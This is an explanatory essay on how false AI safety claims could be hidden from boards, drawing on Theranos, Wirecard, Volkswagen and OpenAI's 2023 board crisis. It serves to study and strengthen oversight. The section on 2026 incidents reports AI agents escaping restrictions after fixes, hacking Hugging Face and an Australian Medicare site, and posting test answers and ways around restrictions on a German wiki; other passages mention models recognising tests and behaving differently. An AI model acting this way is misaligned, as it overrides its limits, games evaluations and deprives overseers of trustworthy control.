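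Investors relied on one another and on the company's partners for reassurance. The appeals court's list of false claims, quoted by Law&Crime, covered the machine, the company's finances, its work with the pharmacy chain Walgreens and the military, and drug companies' supposed validation of its technology. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had put the logos of two drug companies, Pfizer and Schering-Plough, on reports that Theranos had written. An adviser to a family that invested $100 million testified that she had believed Pfizer wrote one of these reports. She also said that the family's advisers had been careful not to check too much, because Holmes might have excluded them from the deal.

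Walgreens offered Theranos tests in its stores, so investors could reasonably assume that it had examined the technology first. Carreyrou reported that Walgreens had hired a laboratory consultant, who asked to see the Theranos laboratory and to compare its results with those of an ordinary one. Theranos refused, and Walgreens went ahead, partly because it feared that a rival chain would get the deal. Each new partner or investor made Theranos's claims look better tested, though none had tested the machine thoroughly.

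Employees in the laboratory knew more. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, both recent graduates, saw Theranos's machines repeatedly fail quality checks. Shultz also objected to how the company handled proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends every laboratory samples whose correct results it already knows. Theranos reported results from machines it had bought rather than its own, so a good score was no evidence that its own technology worked. Shultz complained to Holmes, and Balwani sent him a contemptuous reply. He then resigned and tried to persuade his grandfather George Shultz, a Theranos director, but his grandfather sided with Holmes.

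Both later spoke to Carreyrou, as did a former director of the laboratory. Theranos's lawyers threatened to sue Shultz, whose parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence, and sent Cheung a threatening letter at an address that hardly anyone knew. The same threats a year earlier might well have silenced them. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015.

Cheung had also written to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates American laboratories. At an earlier inspection, according to Carreyrou, Theranos staff had shown a state inspector the laboratory with commercial machines but did not mention the one downstairs with the company's own. The 2015 inspection was more thorough. Dark Daily (2016), a laboratory trade publication, quoted CMS as calling it a "recertification and complaint survey", meaning that it was partly routine and partly a response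 to a complaint. In January 2016 CMS wrote that faults at the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and gave the company ten days to respond. The letter became public within days, as Reuters reported in *Theranos lab poses 'jeopardy to patient health'* (2016), and CMS rejected the company's proposed corrections that March.

The inspection mattered because Theranos could dismiss Carreyrou's sources as disgruntled former staff but could not refuse entry to a regulator with the power to close the laboratory. The inspectors learned much more because they knew what to look for.

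### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, joined the DAX index of Germany's largest listed companies in 2018. It claimed to earn much of its profit through partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, and to hold the proceeds in accounts that a trustee managed. By the end of 2019 these accounts supposedly contained €1.9 billion, about a quarter of everything Wirecard claimed to own, but the money almost certainly did not exist.

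The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. Auditors usually check a bank balance by asking the bank, but the *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY did not do this for a Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion for Wirecard. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY blamed an elaborate fraud, involving people in several countries, that was designed to deceive the auditor. That may be true, but auditors check with the bank to guard against such deception. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

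In 2018 Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore, began investigating allegations of forged contracts, and an outside law firm found evidence to support them. Head office then let Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, take charge of the matter. Gill left under pressure, and his mother helped put him in touch with reporters. Marsalek fled Germany when the company collapsed, and prosecutors regard him as one of the main suspects.

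The *Financial Times* published the allegations in early 2019, and Wirecard's share price plunged. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, responded by banning investors from taking new short positions in the company for two months. It also filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters and several short sellers, on suspicion of market manipulation. Wirecard had encouraged this suspicion by telling prosecutors that its critics were trying to extort money from it. BaFin had some reason to be wary of short sellers, who profit from bad news. But many investors took the ban as a sign that the regulator had looked into Wirecard's accounts and trusted them. BaFin directly supervised only the company's small banking subsidiary, because it had classified the parent as a technology company. Prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters in 2020.

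After the newspaper published more documents, investors pressed the supervisory board to hire a second accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that most of the profits from the partner firms were real, partly because Wirecard and the partners had not supplied the records it needed. That June, two banks in the Philippines told EY that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing its balances were fake. EY refused to approve the accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

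A Munich court ruled in 2022 that Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 were void. Prosecutors charged Markus Braun, the chief executive, with fraud. He denied the charges and said others had deceived him too.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as a clean alternative to petrol. American regulators relied on a laboratory test to approve models for sale. In the test, the car runs on rollers at a fixed sequence of speeds, which carmakers knew in advance. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as the car's speed, how long it had been running and whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. During a test the software switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11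 million cars worldwide had such software.

Volkswagen's diesels would have passed the laboratory test however many times a regulator repeated it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, discovered their excess emissions while trying to show European governments how clean American diesels were. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure three cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a laboratory run by California's air regulator.

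The researchers published these results in 2014, showing that the cars had high emissions on the road but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update. It later admitted in court that the update also made the cars better at recognising a test. Regulators kept testing and then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials about the test-recognition software, and the company formally admitted using it in September.

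Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, had resigned soon after the scandal broke, saying he was aware of no wrongdoing on his part. He has denied the criminal charges American and German prosecutors later brought against him. The engineers who tested the cars on the road detected the false claim but did not establish who knew about it, and years of criminal investigation have not settled what Winterkorn knew.

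### Which methods would work for safety claims

The four companies relied on overlapping methods, and a lab could use most of them to protect a false safety claim.

| Method | Clearest example | How it might protect a false safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Control of information | Enron's audit committee reviewed a year of deals from one sheet of paper; EY accepted balances from a trustee | The board sees management's summary of the test results, not the results |
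| Missing expertise | Theranos's directors had no specialist in laboratory testing | No director can tell whether a test was hard enough |
| Narrow scope | Enron's lawyers agreed not to question the accounting | An inquiry covers a leader's conduct but not the test logs |
| Gamed tests | Volkswagen's cars recognised the emissions test | The lab prepares a model for known questions, or submits a different version from the one it sells |
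| Punished doubters | Theranos threatened former employees; BaFin reported journalists to prosecutors | Staff who doubt a result lose their jobs or face legal threats |

None of these five methods requires false accounts, but money made several of them more effective. Andersen stood to lose $52 million a year if it upset Enron, and Theranos's investors were afraid of missing a profitable deal. Similar pressures could arise at a lab that pays its outside testers or whose staff hold valuable shares.

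Some of these techniques are specific to finance. Enron's Raptors exploited a particular accounting rule, and a lab could not use a hedge to hide a failed weapons test. Wirecard's fake balances went undetected only until someone asked the banks to confirm them. A lab's chief executive could also forge a document, much as Holmes put Pfizer's logo on a Theranos report. A director could expose the forgery by calling the supposed author, but if the lab ran the test itself, there may be no outsider who can confirm the result.

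Directors' lack of expertise is probably a bigger problem for safety claims than for accounts. Enron's audit committee included people who could have understood the Raptors if they had read the paperwork. A lab's directors might read a technical report on a model and still not notice that the model's test was too easy.

Of the methods used in these frauds, gaming tests carries over most directly to AI labs, and Volkswagen's case suggests a partial remedy. The West Virginia engineers needed no access to the company or its software because they could measure emissions from the cars the public drove. An outside tester can likewise buy access to a released model as an ordinary customer and compare its behaviour with what the lab reported. This would not help with a model the lab uses only internally, or with a danger that has to be found before release.

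## Why a false safety claim is harder to prove than a false account

Few safety claims can be checked against an outside party's records or stated as one number that means the same thing to everyone who reads it. A bank balance is such a number, and an auditor can check it because the bank keeps its own record of the account. Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion came to light this way, when two banks told EY that the company was not their customer.

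### Safety claims and bank balances

Accounting standards set out when a company may record a sale and how it must value a debt, so an auditor who thinks the accounts are wrong can point to the rule they break. AI labs have no agreed equivalent for safety claims. Each lab writes its own safety framework, chooses most of its own tests and decides which scores count as dangerous. "The model passed its biology evaluation" could refer to fifty multiple-choice questions or to a month of trials with laboratory staff. If the lab ran the evaluation itself, there may also be no outside party who can confirm the result, the way a bank can confirm a company's balance for an auditor.

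The result also depends on how the lab runs the test. Suppose a model succeeds at a type of dangerous task on 8% of attempts, and the lab's rules restrict any model that scores above 20%. With one attempt per task, the model scores 8% and isn't restricted. If the testers allow ten independent attempts and count a task as solved when any of them works, the model scores 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and is restricted. Both scores are correct, but a determined attacker would probably try more than once.

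Safeguards also affect test results. In an August 2026 report on one of its own security incidents, OpenAI said it had disabled some safeguards during a test to measure the models' true capabilities. A chief executive could quote a score from a test with the safeguards on, which would be accurate and much more reassuring. Models now often identify a situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

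A false bank balance tends to cause trouble eventually, because somebody tries to spend the money, but a false claim about a rare danger may never cause any. Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1%, a critic puts it at 10%, and a director thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a catastrophe, the director's confidence in the chief executive's figure should rise only from 50% to about 52%, because both of them thought a catastrophe was unlikely. Even after ten such years, it should be only about 72%.

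A false safety claim often has several possible innocent explanations, such as a different test set-up, a misread result or an optimistic engineer, whereas a forged bank letter has none. Showing that a safety claim was false therefore does less to show that the leader knew. Accounts also contain estimates, such as the value of an investment that nobody trades, and these can be as hard to disprove as many safety claims.

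### Four kinds of safety claim

Some safety claims are much easier to check than others.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would show that it was false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "This model passed the biology test in May" | The test log or the signed approval |
| Omission | A safety update that leaves out a break-in | Evidence of the break-in |
| Promise | "The safety team will get a fifth of our computing power" | Records of what the team received by the deadline |
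| Judgment | "The risk is low" | Often nothing, unless the leader privately thought otherwise |

Claims of fact, such as the disputed statements to OpenAI's board about safety approvals, are the safety claims most like a bank balance, because a director can often check them against records. A committee either approved a model or didn't, and an approval normally leaves minutes or emails. The main difficulty is vague wording such as "the biology testing is complete", so a director has to ask which version the lab tested, when it ran the tests, what the score was and who signed the result.

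With an omission, a director may not know that there is anything to ask about.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several labs found that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) had entered outside computer systems without permission. These cases provide unusually detailed evidence of how long an incident can go unreported, though they don't show that any chief executive deceived anyone.

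The first incident to become public was at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiled the dates from a talk by OpenAI. On 4 July, the activity of OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an internal software store. OpenAI fixed the flaw the agents had used and deleted the messages they had been leaving one another. The agents found another way out and broke into Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI too. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had come across, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, and realised that the agents were its own. OpenAI said so publicly the next day, and Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah,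 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) objects that OpenAI disclosed the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. That is true, but according to OpenAI's own dates, it came forward only a day after learning it was responsible.

OpenAI has more to explain about a dormant German wiki for programmers. From 24 May, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts there, sharing answers to test questions and ways around restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from the company's own network began browsing the site on 21 June and that the posts stopped the next day. So someone at OpenAI had probably noticed the posts.

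The public learned of the incident on 4 September from outside researchers and from Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI confirmed it the next day but did not say when it had learned of it, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Two people told the Reuters reporters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Four said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely into what its agents were doing, and that others, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

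OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, as a research question to cover in publications, whereas it had handled Hugging Face as a security breach. It also said that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But those reports go to regulators, and a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible. It also shows that a lab that files an incident under research can leave it out of a list of security incidents without saying anything false.

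The third case has the clearest dates because the Australian government released its correspondence. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a government inbox for security tips from the public, and staff read the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

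In *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not known about the breach until August, which accounts for the first 54 of the 83 days. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the other 29 to wanting to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

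OpenAI's description of the breach also changed. In an email on 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of its later statement, which listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The investigation was still going on, so the email may have been an honest mistake. An outsider would need the logs and the investigators' notes from early September to tell whether it was.

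Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI's first disclosure (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). A week later, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a model in a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

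Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that in August it had found a fourth incident, dating from January, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, had reported a separate incident on 4 August from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

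| Incident | When the company knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (July) | OpenAI realised its role on 20 July | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| German wiki (24 May to 22 June) | Some OpenAI staff probably by 21 June; officials weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | 4 September |
| Medicare website (19 June) | OpenAI by 12 August | 23 September |
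| Anthropic's first three incidents | Between 23 and 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident (January) | August | 9 September |

Once it started looking, Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents faster than OpenAI disclosed the wiki or Medicare cases. But it started looking only because a competitor had been caught, and the January incident went unreported for more than seven months. Its July announcement of three incidents was true but incomplete, and a board that received the same announcement could not have known that a fourth existed.

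Outsiders could find the wiki posts because the agents had written them on a public site. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that by 9 September researchers had traced what seemed to be OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more sites. An incident confined to a lab's own network might leave no trace that an outsider could find.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six more incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track, so the Hugging Face and Medicare cases would probably have had no fixed deadline. Employees who want to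 disclose an incident and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. An appeal would help if a middle manager were hiding the incident, but not if the chief executive were.

These accounts give dates for what OpenAI's security team and unnamed officials knew, but not for what Altman or the directors knew. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, to give evidence to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October, and that Altman did not appear.

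A direct question can make an omission easier to prove. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said that OpenAI refused to answer. A refusal is secretive rather than deceptive, but if a company answered "no" while its security team had a record of another case, that would be a false factual claim that an investigator could check.

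### Promises that changed

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman replied publicly that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. After the resignation, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

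This promise was more precise than most, but it is still hard to say exactly what would have broken it. Suppose a lab with 10,000 chips promises a team 20% of them, or 2,000. If the lab later has 40,000 chips, those 2,000 are only 5% of the total, though many employees may have expected the team to have 8,000. "Over four years" could mean an equal amount each year, or very little until the last. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after making the promise, so it could have argued that it still had time to deliver. *Fortune*'s report, if accurate, would still be good evidence that OpenAI was not keeping the promise as the team had understood it.

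The disputes at Anthropic concern its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. It said it would instead publish regular risk reports and try to match or exceed its competitors' safety work. It would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. Chris Painter of METR warned in the same article that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

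Critics had already accused Anthropic of weakening the policy without saying so openly. They noted that it had dropped a commitment to define its next level of safeguards before training models that needed the current level. They also objected that in May 2025 it had narrowed its protections against theft by insiders, shortly before those protections first applied to a model. Anthropic has said the revisions reflect lessons from using a document it always expected to change. It publishes each version of the policy, so outsiders can find the changes by comparing versions, though few people would notice them without an announcement.

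A spoken promise is harder to check. Some people who talked to Anthropic's leaders in its early years say they came away believing the company would not release models more capable than its competitors'. Some employees have since said this was a strategic priority at the time and never a commitment. Without a record of the conversations, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic broke a promise, changed its plans or was misunderstood.

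Even a clear breach is weak evidence of deception, because honest leaders also abandon promises when competitors catch up or money runs short. Suppose one leader in ten is deceptive, and deceptive leaders break 90% of such promises while honest ones under the same commercial pressure break 60%. Among 100 leaders who make a promise, nine deceptive and 54 honest ones will break it, so a breach raises the probability of deception from 10% to only about 14%. These figures are invented, but the increase will be small whenever honest leaders break promises often.

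The best evidence that a leader never meant to keep a promise would date from when the leader made it. If the leader pledged chips to the safety team, a budget that never included them would be suspicious, and an email calling the pledge a recruiting tool would be much stronger evidence. A chief executive who later drops the pledge but lets directors keep believing that the team has its chips is deceiving them about a present fact, and the board can check whether the team has them in the computing records.

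Some promises also depend on a judgment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't deploy highly capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Whoever decides what is sufficient also decides whether OpenAI has kept the promise.

### What a board would need

To check a claim of fact, directors need the original test logs and approvals, and someone who can read them and doesn't report to the chief executive. The logs should identify the exact version of the model, because a lab may keep changing it after the test. The board could also choose a few tests each year for an outsider to repeat, though the outsider would need the same settings, such as the number of attempts and which safeguards were on.

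To catch omissions, a lab needs a register of incidents that any employee can add to and that managers can't delete from. It should include incidents that managers consider research findings, so that relabelling an incident doesn't remove it. The register will contain only what somebody has noticed, so the board also needs an independent search of a sample of transcripts. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for an outsider, which suggests that a second search is worth doing. At every meeting, directors could also ask the chief executive and the head of safety, separately and in writing, whether they know of any incident missing from the register.

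A promise can be checked if it states an amount, a unit and a date, and names someone to measure progress. If a lab pledges computing power to its safety team, the people who run the data centres could send the board a monthly figure for the chips the team actually used. The board should also receive written reasons for any change to a safety framework before the change takes effect. Those reasons might be wrong, but the chief executive could not easily replace them with better ones later.

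Directors can't verify a judgment that the risk is low, but they can find out whether the lab's own experts share it. The people who ran the tests could each write down an estimate before seeing the chief executive's, and the board could read them all. An outside evaluator can also examine the reasoning, as METR has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. A chief executive who says the risk is low when most of the testers put it much higher may sincerely disagree with them. But a chief executive who has seen their estimates and tells the board that the testers agree has made a factual claim that the board can check against those estimates.

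## How OpenAI's board came to distrust its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Many of the details became public only through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder with a competing lab, who accused Altman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time of the dismissal, testified under oath in October 2025. At the trial in May 2026, jurors also heard from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether Altman had been honest.

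By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked at the company. The three independent directors were Toner, an AI policy researcher; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. These three came to distrust Altman over about a year, first because of separate incidents and then because of a warning from Sutskever, who relied heavily on Murati.

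### What the independent directors found out first

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, and that she was used to the board not being informed about things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley also brought up the launch and raised concerns that Altman had not disclosed possible conflicts of interest.

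The omission may have seemed less serious at the time. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that ChatGPT began as a research project and that the model behind it had already been available for more than eight months. Still, a board that learns of a launch from social media cannot ask about its safety beforehand.

Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that, around the same time, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release. The Deployment Safety Board was a committee of OpenAI and Microsoft staff, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed new models and features before release. According to Hagey, Toner asked for proof and found that the committee had approved only one of the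 three additions. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in the *New Yorker* in April 2026.

If these reports are accurate, Toner's request showed that Altman's statement was wrong, but not why. He might have known that two approvals were missing. A subordinate might have told him that all three had gone through, or he might have mistaken an informal go-ahead for an approval. To find out which, the directors would have needed to know what Altman had read or heard before the meeting.

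Hagey also reported that the directors learned by chance that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without a safety review or approval from the committee. An employee mentioned it to one of the independent directors in a hallway as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting, where neither Altman nor Brockman had brought it up. In 2024, Microsoft at first denied to the *New York Times* that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the committee had not reviewed them beforehand. The missed review is therefore well established, but it isn't clear why Altman didn't mention it. He may have wanted to hide it, or he may have thought a small test by a partner wasn't worth the board's time.

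Toner made a broader allegation on a podcast in May 2024. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board "inaccurate information" about the company's formal safety processes, which she said made it basically impossible for directors to know how well those processes were working. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept revisiting the matter, and that an independent review had found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety. But that finding is about why the directors dismissed Altman, so it doesn't rule out that he gave them inaccurate information about safety.

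Even if the directors had confirmed all three approvals, they would not have known whether the committee's tests were any good. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for *The Verge*. Toner described the committee's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

In the summer of 2023, according to Hagey, a director overheard a dinner-party guest complaining about who received the profits of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. The board asked questions and discovered that Altman owned the fund. Toner alleged that he had not told the board this while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. The company said in 2024 that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to set it up and was always meant to be temporary. That is plausible, but it doesn't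 explain why the board had to find out for itself. Altman gave up control of the fund in spring 2024.

### The warning from Sutskever and Murati

Murati first took her complaints to Altman himself. In a September 2022 memo, she told him that constant panic about projects and goals was creating "chaos and churn". The memo, labelled in its title as accessible only to Altman, became public at the trial, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. In the passages the report quotes, Murati complains of poor management but does not accuse Altman of lying.

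Her later allegation about a safety review is more serious. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati testified Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had told the truth, she said no. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Murati said she had asked Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the Deployment Safety Board reviewed the model.

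If Altman lied about this, he lied to a subordinate, not to the directors, and the review went ahead anyway. But Murati could check his statement because she worked with both men and could ask Kwon. An outside director would probably never have heard the statement.

Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year, but he says in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he didn't consider it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". It became feasible after three directors left between March and July 2023. The investor Reid Hoffman cited possible conflicts with his other AI investments, and Will Hurd ran for president. The departures cut the board from nine directors to six, which lowered the votes needed for a dismissal from five to four, the number that Sutskever and the three independent directors had together.

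In October 2023 Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic and implicitly criticised OpenAI. Sutskever found this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and testified that he had at one point supported removing her. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. The directors could easily check this by asking McCauley. The dispute also put at risk the four votes needed to dismiss Altman, because the other three directors could not have dismissed him if a friend of his had taken Toner's seat.

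Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She attributed the decision to "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. The independent directors therefore did not move to dismiss him until an insider came forward, although they already knew about ChatGPT, the GPT-4 approvals, the test in India and the startup fund.

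After several conversations, one of the independent directors, whom Sutskever thought was most likely D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then compiled a 52-page memo. On the first page, he wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that he wanted the directors to know this and that he thought dismissal was appropriate. He also wrote a memo critical of Brockman. The *New Yorker* described about 70 pages of material, perhaps because it counted both memos.

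Sutskever was worried about a leak, so he sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". On 16 November the three directors and Sutskever signed the decision to dismiss Altman and announced it the next day.

### How good the evidence was

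A lawyer for OpenAI questioned Sutskever about his sources. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati. In the section on GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion, but he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety committee. He admitted that he had thought he knew whether Altman wanted it to, but did not actually know.

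The memo also claimed that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had apparently heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever didn't check the claim with Lightcap. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever, who had fully believed Murati, said it had not occurred to him.

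Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they did. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He did not say that he had changed his mind about what Altman had done.

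An invented example shows how much the number of sources matters. Suppose directors see a 10% chance that their chief executive is deceiving them, or odds of 1 to 9. They then hear five reports, each twice as likely if the chief executive is deceptive. If the reports come from five independent people, the odds rise to 32 to 9, or about 78%. If all five repeat one person's account, and that account is only twice as likely if the chief executive is deceptive, the odds rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%. For the same reason, 52 pages of screenshots from one colleague could be much weaker evidence than they look.

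The comparison is too harsh on OpenAI's directors in two respects. A screenshot of someone's own messages is better evidence than a rumour, even when a critic chose which messages to include. The directors also had evidence that did not come from Murati. Toner had looked into the GPT-4 approvals herself, and Sutskever had first-hand experience of Altman. He testified, for example, that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run, though Altman may have been trying to avoid an argument rather than lying.

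The witnesses had mixed motives. By the time they testified, Sutskever and Murati had both founded AI companies, and Musk's lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest. But Sutskever wrote the memo before he founded a competing company and before Musk sued. When he testified, he also still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

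Altman rejected the accusation in court, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. Most honest people would have to give the same answer. Altman acknowledged that business associates had called him a liar, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) also reports.

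Others at OpenAI supported Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always been honest with him in their direct dealings. Achiam had recently criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics in public, so he was evidently willing to disagree with the company. His testimony is good evidence that Altman did not deceive everyone, but it doesn't show whether Altman was honest with Murati or the board. Trial documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman said he generally stepped aside from decisions when there might be a conflict. Partly in response to the documents, Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. But Taylor joined the board only after the dismissal, so he had no direct experience of how open Altman had been with the earlier directors.

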